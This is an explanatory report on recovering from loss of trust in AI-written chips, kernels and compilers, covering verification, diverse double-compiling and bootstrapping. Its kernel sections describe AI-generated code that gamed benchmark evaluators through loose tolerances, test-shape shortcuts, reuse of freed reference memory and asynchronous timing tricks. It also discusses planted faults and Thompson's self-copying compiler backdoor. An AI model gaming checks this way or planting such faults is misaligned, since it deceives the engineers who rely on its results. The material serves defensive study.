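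### Replacing AlphaChip before tape-out

If Google stopped trusting AlphaChip while designing a chip with 25 of its layouts, as many as Trillium has, it could use Cadence's placer to make new ones. The placer never took more than two hours per layout in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so one machine could produce all 25 macro layouts in about two days. The full evaluations would take up to three days each, but engineers could run them in parallel. If the results were good enough, the team would have functional and performance replacements within a week or two.

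If Google's claims about its own blocks are correct, the software's first attempts would not be good enough, and engineers would have to improve them. If each block took one engineer six weeks, 25 blocks would take about three person-years, or 15 weeks for a team of ten. Losing the 6.2% reduction in wire length that Google reports would make the wires in these blocks about 6.6% longer.

Longer wires slow down signals and take more energy to switch. If wires accounted for 40% of a block's power, making them 6.6% longer would raise its power by a modest 2.6% or so. One slow path could matter more if it forced the whole chip to run at a lower clock speed.

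As with rewritten circuits, the switch gets harder as tape-out approaches, because moving a macro can invalidate the positions of nearby cells, their wire routes and the timing corrections engineers have already made.

Google could also keep the layouts it already has. AlphaChip places macros and does not change the netlist, so a bad placement normally makes a circuit slow or hard to wire but does not change what it computes. Conventional tools measure the timing and check the finished geometry against the netlist. An AI that rewrites RTL can change what the circuit computes, so engineers have more to check.

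### What engineers can change after manufacture

Once the factory has made the chips, nobody can move their macros. Engineers can only work around a bad layout, repair some of its wiring or replace the chips.

The quickest workaround is to change the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. If a signal needs 1.05 nanoseconds but the clock cycle lasts 1 nanosecond, engineers can lower the clock speed from 1 GHz to about 950 MHz. Every chip then does about 5% less work per second when arithmetic is the bottleneck. Raising the voltage may also speed up the signal, but the chip then uses more power and produces more heat. If only one operation uses the slow path, the compiler may be able to avoid that operation.

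In late 2007, AMD found a fault in the part of its new Phenom processors that stores recently used memory addresses. A firmware update avoided the fault but slowed the processors by around 10%, by AMD's estimate. Corrected chips arrived in the spring of 2008.

Companies can also disable part of a chip. NVIDIA's H100 design, for example, has 144 main processors, but the company enables at most 132, so a chip with a few damaged ones is still usable. This works well for random manufacturing damage but doesn't help much with a bad layout, because every copy of the block has the same layout. Disabling the block is practical only if the chip can work without any copies of it.

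Engineers can repair some faults in new chips by changing only the metal wiring, which the factory adds in layers on top of the transistors. The factory then needs new masks, the templates for printing a layer, only for the metal layers that changed, and it can use wafers with finished transistors but unfinished wiring. Engineers can reroute a slow wire this way or connect spare gates left on the chip for repairs. But a memory array is made of transistors, so new wiring cannot move it. Engineers can therefore fix individual connections in an AlphaChip layout this way, but they cannot replace the layout.

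Intel's experience in 2011 gives an idea of the time and cost. On 31 January, the company announced that a circuit in a chip supporting its new processors could fail over time and cut off hard drives. Reports at the time described the repair as a change to a metal layer. Intel expected to ship corrected chips from late February and restore full supply in April. It estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million and that it would lose another $300 million in revenue. Most of that money went on chips and computers that had already left the factory, so a company that caught the same fault earlier would pay far less. Neither this fault nor AMD's had anything to do with AI.

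To replace a whole layout, the company also needs new masks for the transistors and has to manufacture the chip from the beginning. It may prefer to wait for the next generation. Google's tape-outs of TPU v5e, TPU v5p and Trillium were about 13 months apart, and a new chip takes months more to manufacture and test before it can do useful work. If an AlphaChip layout only wasted a few per cent of a block's power, Google would have little reason to act before the next generation.

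## Hidden faults and the checks that can find them

A bad chip layout wastes time or power, and engineers can measure both. A fault in code or a circuit can be harder to notice, because it may produce wrong results only on rare inputs, and every test may miss it. Engineers who suspect such a fault need to find it or prove it isn't there before they can decide whether to replace the component.

### Three ways a component loses trust

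The first possibility is an ordinary bug. For example, VibeTensor's agents sometimes failed to clear a buffer. This bug benefited nobody, and a test over several training steps exposed it.

A candidate may also get a high score from the evaluator without doing its job, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen even if the LLM doesn't intend it, because a search that keeps the best of several hundred candidates will also keep one that scores well for the wrong reason, such as the cache policy that ran faster because it lost data.

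Finally, someone with access to the AI or its output could plant a fault. Such a fault would probably appear only under conditions that tests are unlikely to create.

The cause of a fault determines how many other components engineers have to check. After an ordinary bug, they can fix the component and check others with similar code. If a candidate has fooled the evaluator, they should retest everything that the same evaluator approved. A planted fault puts every component from the same source in doubt. Engineers often can't tell these cases apart at the start of an investigation, because a missing check looks the same whether the author forgot it or left it out deliberately.

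### Kernels that passed without doing the work

KernelBench is a widely used set of problems for testing how well LLMs write kernels. One problem is softmax, which turns each row of a table into positive numbers that add up to 1. The rows have 393,216 entries, so a typical correct entry is about 0.0000025. In the 16-bit format that Agarwal and colleagues used, the evaluator accepts any entry within about 0.01 of the correct one, so a table full of zeros passes.

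Two wrong kernels got through this gap. One applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 rather than 1. It ran 1.74 times as fast as the existing code, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result. The other ran 283 times as fast but wrote only 0.3% of its output. The researchers investigated it only because no kernel could move the required data that fast. KernelBench also checks for cheating by looking for calls to existing libraries, but these kernels made none. They may just have been bad code, since nothing in the experiment trained the LLM to find loopholes.

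Better tests are easy to write once someone has seen the problem. Measuring the error relative to the size of the correct result would catch both kernels, and so would adding up each row. But a faulty test can reject good code. Agarwal and colleagues at first found errors of 140% in three correct convolution kernels, because their test had given the kernel and the reference different random weights. They found four of their ten measurement mistakes by running a handwritten kernel they knew to be correct through the whole procedure.

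Another gap was the choice of inputs, which KernelBench draws from the range 0 to 1. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so it doesn't change these inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. The kernel scored 374 times PyTorch's speed. The researchers added tests with negative, larger and much smaller numbers, which exposed shortcuts of this kind on 11.6% of the problems.

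Some kernels exploit the way the evaluator runs. If the evaluator computes the correct answer first and then frees the memory, a kernel can request new memory, receive the old answer and return it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a simple defence, which is to keep the correct answer in memory until the comparison is over. Other kernels start the computation in a separate queue and return at once, so the timer measures almost nothing. The computation finishes before the evaluator compares the results, so the results are correct. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids this by putting the kernel into a real serving system and timing the system's responses from another process.

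In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced that its agent wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outside programmers soon found kernels that did not work as claimed. The company acknowledged that its agent had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, and it withdrew the affected results.

Such cases were still common a year later. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA ran an agent on real kernel problems and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for trying to game the evaluator. The submissions were candidates in a search, and good checks should remove most of the flagged ones before deployment.

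Many answers in Alibaba's benchmark took a milder shortcut and called existing code. Kimi-K2.6 solved 23 of the 30 operators completely, but most of the GPU time went to code in the language that Yang and colleagues had requested on only 10 operators. Answers that call existing code give correct results and would be very easy to replace by hand. But a company may credit the AI with kernels it never wrote, and find out only when it moves to a chip that lacks the library those answers call.

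### What random tests can miss

Suppose a kernel gives a wrong result on one input in a million. A single random test misses the fault with probability 0.999999, so the chance that n independent tests all miss it is 0.999999ⁿ:

| Random tests | Chance that all of them miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% |

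Ten thousand tests would almost certainly miss a fault that affects about one request in a million. In a service that handles a trillion requests a day, that fault would cause about a million wrong results daily.

The number of cases a test run covers depends on the fault. A kernel that adds two lists handles each pair of numbers separately, so a single run on lists of a billion numbers tests a billion pairs. Random testing therefore works well for faults that depend on the values in a pair. If the fault depends on the length of the list or the number of requests in a batch, the same run tests only one case.

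The calculation also assumes that tests and real use draw on the same inputs. The false ReLU kernel was wrong for every negative number, but no number of test inputs between 0 and 1 could have exposed it. Engineers therefore add inputs they expect to cause trouble, such as zeros, very large numbers and lengths that don't divide evenly into tiles. They can also replay recorded traffic.

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel by GPT-4.1 in which each thread processes four numbers and separate code handles any left over. The paper reports that several groups of threads can write the same leftover result, but only if the list's length is not a multiple of four. Tests that vary the numbers but always use a length divisible by four never run the code for leftovers. As printed, the kernel has this problem only if each group contains one or two threads, while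 real kernels normally use at least 128 per group. The colliding threads would also write the same value. The fault is therefore real but probably harmless, and a tester could spend a long time trying to reproduce it without success.

Random tests offer almost no protection against a planted fault. If one particular 64-bit number triggered the fault, a million random tests per second for a year would have less than a two-in-a-million chance of hitting that number. Reading the code or proving properties of it would be more useful.

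### How Anthropic withdrew a faulty token selector

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company dealt with a fault that its tests had missed. The fault was in the compiler for Google's TPUs, which Anthropic uses to serve some of its Claude models. Nobody reported that an AI had written the code, but the case is a useful example of how to withdraw a component, whoever made it.

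To choose the next token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate. The serving software keeps the most probable ones, typically until their probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%, and picks one of them at random. The model is spread over many chips, which have to coordinate to find the most probable tokens. Anthropic used a fast method called approximate top-k. It could miss a few unlikely tokens, which should not have affected quality.

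In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, in which two numbers near 0.4 can round to the same value if they differ by less than about 0.002. The compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the token selection code to fix the underlying mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding another fault they didn't know about, which made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The new code went into service on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates).

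Two other faults were affecting Claude when users complained about poor answers. One sent requests to the wrong type of server and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The complaints therefore varied by model and platform and did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

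The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. However, the code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so engineers could compare the TPU results with those.

Anthropic rolled back the code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, nine or ten days after the change. It did the same for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the fault. Engineers never reproduced the problem on Sonnet 4 but rolled back its code too. This was sensible because waiting for proof would have left users exposed to an intermittent fault.

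Returning to the old code restored the workaround but did not fix the compiler fault. Anthropic worked with the compiler's developers on a repair and meanwhile switched to exact top-k, which finds the most probable tokens without approximation. Exact top-k had once been too slow to use, but when engineers tested it again during the investigation, the slowdown was smaller, and the company accepted what it called a minor loss of efficiency. A team with a slow fallback should likewise test it again before rejecting it, since hardware and compilers may have changed.

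### Proving that two circuits agree

For circuits, engineers can often use equivalence checking instead of testing a sample of inputs. Software connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs and searches for input values that make their outputs differ. If it finds any, engineers can simulate that case to see what went wrong. If it proves that none exist, the two circuits compute the same function.

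Two 64-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. The software instead looks for points inside the two circuits that always carry the same signal, proves them equal and uses them to simplify the rest of the comparison. This method suits the adders that NVIDIA designed with reinforcement learning because, despite their irregular arrangements, they must produce the same carry at each position as a textbook adder.

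Multipliers are harder to compare because two designs can add the partial products in such different orders that few of their internal signals match, and the software may run out of time. Designs that store values at different stages also need a more complicated comparison across several clock cycles.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Suppose an AI removes a wire because the surrounding circuits never send a value that needs it. Engineers have to state this restriction before the check can succeed, and if it is false, a broken circuit has passed. The old circuit may also contain a bug, in which case a proof that the two circuits match means the new one has it too.

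### Checking a compiler's output each time

Translation validation applies a similar idea to compilers. Each time a compiler pass runs, a checker compares the program before and after it, so no one has to prove the pass correct for every program. An engineer can then use the pass without trusting whoever wrote it. If the check fails, the compiler can keep the earlier version and lose only the optimisation.

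For example, a pass might simplify `x * 2 / 2` to `x`. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic but not with 8-bit unsigned numbers, which run from 0 to 255. If x is 200, multiplying by 2 wraps around to 144, and dividing by 2 gives 72. A checker would use a solver to find a value of x for which the results differ, such as 200. This method can catch errors like the one in Carlini's C compiler, where an optimisation ignored what happens when a number is too large for its type.

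Loops are the hardest code to check. Alive2, a checker for LLVM, analyses only a limited number of repetitions of a loop, so it can miss an error that appears later. Large functions and complicated uses of memory can also make the solver stop without an answer, and engineers then have to rely on tests or leave the code unoptimised.

### What researchers have proved about GPU kernels

Threads on a GPU run in no fixed order, which makes kernels harder to check than ordinary programs. If one thread writes a value while another reads or writes it, with nothing to enforce an order, the kernel has a data race and its result may depend on timing. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines that is missing one instruction to make threads wait for each other, so one thread can overwrite data that another still needs. The kernel may pass every test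 on a GPU where the reads happen to finish first.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, present a checker called Volta that finds such races and compares results. Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, which produces a formula for every output. For a row with two entries, a simple softmax kernel gives this for the first output:

e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂)

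The version in FlashAttention subtracts the larger entry, M, before computing the exponentials:

e^(x₁ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so Volta accepts the kernels as equivalent. It took less than three minutes on each benchmark, including convolution, matrix multiplication and attention, and used no LLM. Its main restriction is that it needs the number of threads and the data sizes in advance, so a proof for one shape does not apply to another.

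Other systems let an LLM write the proof and check it with conventional software, which rejects wrong proofs. LARK, which uses Lean as the checker, first proves that a kernel has no data races. An LLM then divides the kernel into segments, Lean checks that the segments together match the original, and the LLM proves each one equal to the corresponding PyTorch operation.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, also use Lean, together with VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs that ProofWright uses as well. The table shows the share of kernels that each system proved:

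| System and test | Same result as the reference | No data races |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWright, KernelBench's single operations | 14% | 74% |
| Browne and colleagues, 30 selected problems, Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 77% |
| LARK, 12 single operations, GLM 5.3 | 83% | part of the same proof |
| LARK, 5 fused operations, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | part of the same proof |
| LARK, 10 adapted production kernels | 90% | part of the same proof |

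The rows are not directly comparable. Browne and colleagues chose problems that their software could represent, and 22 of their 30 kernels passed both checks. The percentages for LARK come from small samples. Still, ProofWright could prove only 14% of kernels equal to their references in late 2025, and a year later, when LLMs had become much better at writing proofs, LARK handled attention kernels.

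Zhang, Nie and colleagues also made 42 versions of proven kernels with one deliberate mistake each, such as a wrong operator, a wrong address or a missing wait instruction. LARK rejected all of them. This is encouraging for detecting planted faults too, although someone planting a fault would try to choose one the proof doesn't cover.

The production kernel that failed was a softmax from llm.c, a well-known project for training language models. One thread read a value that another might be writing at the same time. The kernel then discarded the value, so the race did no harm, but LARK rejects every race. The nine successful proofs apply to kernels that the researchers had to adapt before checking. Almost all the kernels had at least one change that could affect their meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. One of the nine kernels came from a project named flash-attention-minimal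 and is much simpler than the attention kernels in a large serving system.

Volta and LARK cannot yet check most of the fastest H100 and Blackwell kernels, because those kernels rely on asynchronous operations, such as background copying, that both leave out.

### Rounding differences, harmless and harmful

Floating-point arithmetic makes it hard to say what should be proved about a kernel. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, while subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. Fast kernels add numbers in a different order from the reference implementation, so their results almost never match its results to the last bit, according to Driscoll and colleagues. Most of these differences are tiny and harmless.

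Volta and LARK avoid the problem by treating numbers as exact. That lets them accept a harmless change of order, but also some harmful changes. For example, the two softmax formulas are equal in exact arithmetic. If an AI removed the subtraction of M from an attention kernel, the proof would still succeed, even though high scores would then produce numbers too large for the 32-bit format. Zhang, Nie and colleagues state that LARK proves nothing about rounding or overflow, and they leave those to tests.

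Browne and colleagues take the stricter approach of requiring the same 32-bit result for every input. Their system rejected a kernel that returned −0 where PyTorch returns +0, a difference few users would notice. It also rejected a softmax kernel, written by the weaker of their two models, that ignored entries marked "not a number". This difference matters more because engineers often learn from such entries that an earlier calculation has failed.

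Exponentials need special treatment because chips and libraries round them differently. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function and prove that the kernel and the reference apply it to the same numbers. The proof holds if both call the same library routine, but it may not hold when the reference runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU. Their system also treats the order of addition as part of the specification. This suits simple kernels but excludes many fast ones, though they say that speed was not their goal.

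Engineers would prefer a proof that a fast kernel's error never exceeds a stated limit, but none of these systems provides one. Even with such a proof, someone would have to choose the limit. *RealisticTritonBench* notes that whether a deviation is acceptable can depend on the calculations that follow, so it also measures the accuracy of the complete model. That test can reveal a harmful deviation, but only on the questions it includes.

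### When a proof can take the place of a rewrite

If trusted software has proved a component correct, it may seem unnecessary for anyone to understand or rewrite it. Even the suspect AI could supply the proof, because Lean checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it. LARK exports each proof in a form that others can check without LARK or an LLM. Rewriting by hand gives no comparable guarantee. The race condition in llm.c suggests that such a mistake can go unnoticed even in a widely used kernel that people can read.

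The argument works best for arithmetic circuits. The specification of an adder is short, people can agree on it, and conventional tools measure the circuit's speed and area. If a team lost confidence in the AI that designed an adder, it could run equivalence checking on the final design and keep the circuit. Redesigning it would make the circuit larger and add little assurance. This assumes that the checking software and the compiler that built it are sound.

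A proof replaces only part of the work of checking a kernel. The team still has to test for overflow and rounding errors. LARK's proof covers the results a kernel is supposed to write, but not whether the kernel also writes elsewhere in memory, so a team that suspects tampering would need a memory check such as the one in VerCors. The team would also have to review LARK's formal description of each PyTorch operation, because an LLM wrote those descriptions and no proof covers them. This is still less work than reviewing every kernel, since many kernels can share one description.

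The argument fails when nobody can specify what counts as correct. A proof can't show that Borg's ranking of machines is good, though it can show that the ranking rule never puts a job on a machine without room for it, which the design already guarantees. The same applies to the neural network in LLVM and to a chip layout. For a large program that agents wrote from scratch, the specification may be nearly as hard to get right as the program. Browne and colleagues warn that people can trust a proof too much if they forget its conditions.

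Even if a kernel has been proven, a company needs a new kernel and a new proof when it buys a new chip or adopts a new number format. LARK's proof for one attention kernel took Claude Opus 5.5 more than 170 million input tokens, mostly from rereading the code and error messages. Specialists working without an LLM would probably find it quicker to rewrite a simple kernel than to prove a complicated one. They could keep using a proven H100 kernel for as long as the company keeps its H100s, and spend their time writing the kernel for the next chip.

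## Rebuilding several components at once

A company may lose trust in several components at once, for instance because one AI wrote them all or the same evaluator approved them. Replacing each one separately would not be enough. If engineers rewrite a suspect kernel by hand, the suspect compiler still translates their code and the suspect chip still runs it. They have to rebuild the parts in the right order, and they need at least one tool from outside the suspect group to start with.

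### Dependencies in a small example

Suppose an AI changed four parts of a system that serves a language model: the C++ compiler that builds the company's tools, the GPU compiler, an attention kernel and a multiplier inside the accelerator. In this diagram, an arrow means that a fault in one part can spoil the next:

```
C++ compiler --> GPU compiler --> attention kernel --> answers

^

|

accelerator
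```

The team should work from left to right:

1. Set up ordinary computers that the AI's changes never reached, and do all the rebuilding on them. Compilers don't need the accelerator, so its multiplier cannot affect this work.
2. Rebuild the C++ compiler with an unrelated compiler.
3. Return the GPU compiler's source to a version without the AI's changes, and build it with the new C++ compiler.
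4. Compile a handwritten or older kernel with the rebuilt GPU compiler.
5. Run the kernel on an older accelerator without the suspect multiplier and compare the results with an ordinary processor's. Then repeat the test on the suspect accelerator. If only the suspect accelerator gives wrong results, the chip is the likely cause.

The order applies to building and testing, but people can write code at any time. Suppose rebuilding the C++ compiler takes 3 days, rebuilding the GPU compiler 5, writing the kernel 10, and compiling and testing it 2. Done one after another, these jobs take 20 days, but the team can finish in 12 if some engineers write the kernel while others rebuild the compilers. The engineers writing the kernel will probably use the suspect compiler for early trials, which is fine as long as they repeat the tests with the rebuilt one.

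Finding the faulty part is harder when several have been rebuilt at once. Four parts, each with an old and a new version, can be combined in 16 ways. Swapping one part at a time may not be enough, because one fault can hide another. In Anthropic's token selection code, for example, a workaround hid a fault.

The diagram also omits that a C++ compiler is usually itself a C++ program, built by an earlier copy of the compiler. If the team distrusts every copy it has, it has no trusted compiler with which to start rebuilding.

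### Thompson's argument about compilers

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained the danger of this loop and illustrated it with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. The first person to add `\v` to the compiler has to put the number 11 in its source. Once that compiler is in use, the source of the next version can define `\v` as `\v`, because the compiler that builds it already translates `\v` to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still contains it.

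A compiler can pass on harmful code in the same way. Thompson changed a C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Another change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He could then delete both changes from the source, and anyone who used the altered compiler to rebuild it from that clean source would still get an altered one. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

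Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time the group rebuilt it. The group noticed and experimented until the self-copying stopped working, though Thompson was not sure its members ever understood what they had found.

Most AI-generated components in compilers call for much less suspicion than a compiler like Thompson's. LLVM's inlining network, for example, affects the size of a program but does not copy itself. If engineers switch it off, rebuilding the compiler twice removes its influence. The first new copy still has the layout that the network chose, because the old compiler built it, but the second does not. Tampering like Thompson's would survive any number of rebuilds, so a team that suspects it needs a compiler from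 somewhere else.

### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested in 1998 that a second compiler could expose such a change. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper first presented in 2005, worked the idea out and tested it. Call the suspect compiler A and its source code s. The team also needs another compiler, T, that it has reason to trust. It then does the following:

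1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. This does not show that A is honest, only that it gives the same output each time.
2. Compile s with T, and call the result B.
3. Compile s with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A bit by bit. If they are identical, the source accurately describes A.

The second compilation is needed because two compilers rarely turn the same source into the same machine code, so B would rarely match A. Suppose s tells the compiler to translate "double this number" as x + x, while T translates it as a shift of the binary digits. A compiled itself, so it contains additions. B contains shifts because T built it, but it writes additions because it follows s. C, which B built, therefore contains additions, as A does.

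A never runs in steps 2 and 3, so code hidden in A cannot affect C. If C and A differ, then either A contains something that isn't in the source, or the team failed to control the conditions. For example, the two compilations of s that should match must use the same settings, and a timestamp in the output can cause a difference by itself.

The compiler T can be slow or produce code for another processor, provided that it compiles s correctly. It could even contain hidden code, as long as that code doesn't interfere with s in the same way as A's. An attacker would have to tamper with both compilers, and the defender can choose or write T after the attack.

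Wheeler first tested the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with GCC as the trusted compiler. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), adds a formal proof and applies the method to GCC and to a Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. It also extends the method to compilers that do not compile themselves. This matters for machine learning because GPU compilers such as XLA are written in C++ and built with a separate compiler.

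The method shows only that the binary matches the source, which can still be wrong. All 11 bugs that Regehr's tests exposed in Claude's C compiler were in its source code, so the method would have revealed none of them. It would also miss the apparent sign error in Magellan's inlining rule. Someone still has to read the source, but Wheeler considers this a big improvement, since programmers read source code every day and almost never read machine code.

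Reading only the latest source may not be enough either. Wheeler warns that someone could add harmful code to one release and remove it from the next, by which time the compiler would be passing it on to new versions of itself. A team that suspects an AI contributor should therefore check every release since the AI started contributing, or start again from a release that predates it. An old compiler is also a better choice for the trusted compiler, T, because nobody could have prepared it to tamper with a program that did not yet exist. Wheeler recommends using protected copies of the original media, since someone could have altered a version now available online.

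A second compiler is often less independent than it looks. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems share so much software.

### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling needs a build process that gives the same output for the same source. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) works on this for ordinary software. It aims to let several independent parties build a program and agree on whether anyone interfered with it. Borisov (2026), in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, reports that packages must now be reproducible to enter the testing version of Debian, a Linux distribution.

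However, somebody has to do the comparison. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users gain nothing unless independent parties rebuild the software and package managers act on the results. According to the paper, no package manager was known to do so. By June 2026, Reproducible Builds had presented a demonstration of a Debian computer that installs only packages that others have reproduced.

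Two parties can also get matching results because they share the same compromised tool. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a build tool other than the compiler can carry a compromise like Thompson's, and that neither reproducible builds nor double-compiling reveals it if both builds rely on that tool. Wheeler's answer to this kind of problem is to suspect everything on the machine, including the operating system, and rebuild all of it in a separate environment.

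An AI-written kernel can have a reproducible build even though nobody can repeat the LLM session that produced it. The source file is fixed once the LLM has written it. GPU software adds some complications of its own:

- Build output can vary. In Reproducible Builds' *Notes for ffmpeg*, Debian's testers record unexplained differences in files of PTX, the assembly-like code that NVIDIA's compilers produce. This is a single package, so it says little about how common the problem is.
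- If an autotuner finds two kernels almost equally fast, two builds of the same model may end up with different ones. A team can avoid this by saving the choices and reusing them.
- Some kernels give slightly different results each time they run. PyTorch's documentation says that the FlashAttention option does this by default when it computes gradients. A team that wants to compare two training runs exactly has to turn on a deterministic mode first.

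### Growing a compiler from a few hundred bytes

A team that does not trust any existing compiler can build one from almost nothing. Linux distributions normally start from a "seed" of ready-made programs, including a C compiler, and use it to build everything else. The seed for Guix, a Linux distribution whose developers have worked on this problem for years, used to be about 250 MB. According to Guix's manual, inspecting that much machine code is nearly impossible. Reading it at one byte per second would take almost eight years without a break.

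Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) describes how the developers reduced the root of this process to a program of 357 bytes, which a person could go through in an afternoon. The program, hex0, does hardly anything. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits such as 58 and writes the corresponding bytes. But that is enough to build a slightly better assembler from a text file that people can read, and the process continues from there:

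1. A series of small assemblers leads to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
2. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which contains a more capable C compiler.
3. Mes builds a version of the Tiny C Compiler.
4. The Tiny C Compiler leads to GCC 2.95.3, an old version of GCC.
5. Old versions of GCC build newer ones, and these build the rest of the system.

More than 22,000 packages are now built up from those 357 bytes. The developers still had to trust a 25 MiB program that directs the early steps, as well as the Linux kernel and the processor. Another project, StageX, starts from 181 bytes and builds up to GCC 13.1, according to *bootstrapping journey*.

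The work took years, partly because starting from scratch had become harder. GNU's developers had much of this in place in the early 1990s, but the Guix project found that people had since forgotten it. Two later changes, neither of them a mistake, also added requirements. In 2013, GCC began to require a C++ compiler, so a team with only a C compiler could no longer build the current version. The GNU C library began to require Python in 2018.

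New hardware causes a similar problem. GCC 2.95.3 is a convenient step in the chain, but it does not support RISC-V processors. The first official GCC that does needs C++ to build, so volunteers had to add RISC-V support to an older version. Anyone who falls back on a GPU compiler that predates AI contributions may have to do similar work, because that compiler will not support the newest chips.

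### How far the methods reach into GPU software and chips

These methods come from a world of open source code and ordinary processors. Machine learning infrastructure is only partly like that:

| Part | What a team outside the vendor can do | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| C++ compiler | Rebuild it from a seed or check it by double-compiling | The source code and the processor |
| LLVM, XLA and Triton | Rebuild them with the checked C++ compiler | The source code and the processor |
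| cuBLAS and other closed NVIDIA software | Compare its results with those of other software | Whatever the tests miss |
| The accelerator itself | Compare its results with those of other chips | Whatever the tests miss |

For NVIDIA GPUs, the open compilers normally produce PTX, which NVIDIA's closed assembler translates into the final machine code. So a team can write a kernel by hand, compile it with a GPU compiler it has rebuilt from source, and still depend on a program it cannot inspect.

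NVIDIA has the source code for its own software, so it could check the software by double-compiling or let an outside organisation do so. Wheeler suggests that a trusted body, such as a government agency, could check a proprietary program and publish a digital fingerprint of the correct binary. Customers could then compare their copies with the fingerprint without seeing the source. This seems the most realistic option for cuBLAS, though it depends on NVIDIA's cooperation.

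A team can run the same calculation on chips from different companies. If an NVIDIA GPU, a TPU and an ordinary processor agree to within rounding error, they are unlikely to share a fault on that input. If one of them disagrees, the team can start by checking that one. This is still testing, so it gives little evidence about rare inputs.

Thompson warned that faults are harder to detect at lower levels, and chips are the hardest case. Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling could work for hardware in principle, but he sees two obstacles. Chip companies license blocks from suppliers who often forbid them to examine the contents, so they may not be allowed to know what should be on the chip. Comparing a physical chip with its design is also much harder than comparing two files. An X-ray method that researchers demonstrated in 2019 may eventually help, because it could map a whole chip without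 damaging it. Even then, a company that found a fault could not do much about the chips it already had.

A team has more control over the computers it uses for the rebuilding. It can use old ones, from before AI systems had any part in designing processors. They will be slow, but speed doesn't matter much for a compiler that the team builds once.

### How much code people still write and review

All these methods assume that someone can read the source and decide whether it is right. AI systems now write so much of it that this assumption is becoming less certain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People wrote only part of the rest, because conventional code generators also produced some of it.

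The amount of code has grown too. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. At the 2024 rate, the same engineers would need two years to write that quarter's code. A company that loses trust in its main coding AI cannot expect to rewrite a year's work by hand within a year, even though it would not need to replace all of the code and Anthropic says that line counts exaggerate the gain in productivity.

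The obvious alternative is to review the existing code, but human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company also has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. A test on past changes found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but if the company began to doubt Claude, it could no longer rely on either the main author of its code or one of its reviewers.

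Incidents would also take longer to resolve. In one case, an upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Its engineers could evidently still do such work at the time, but some get little practice. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

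These are individual comments from Anthropic's internal discussions, so they do not show how common the problem is. They also come from a company where many employees would find the work interesting enough to relearn. Still, someone who has not programmed for five months will probably write a GPU kernel less well than they could have before.

### Whether it matters if nobody understands the code

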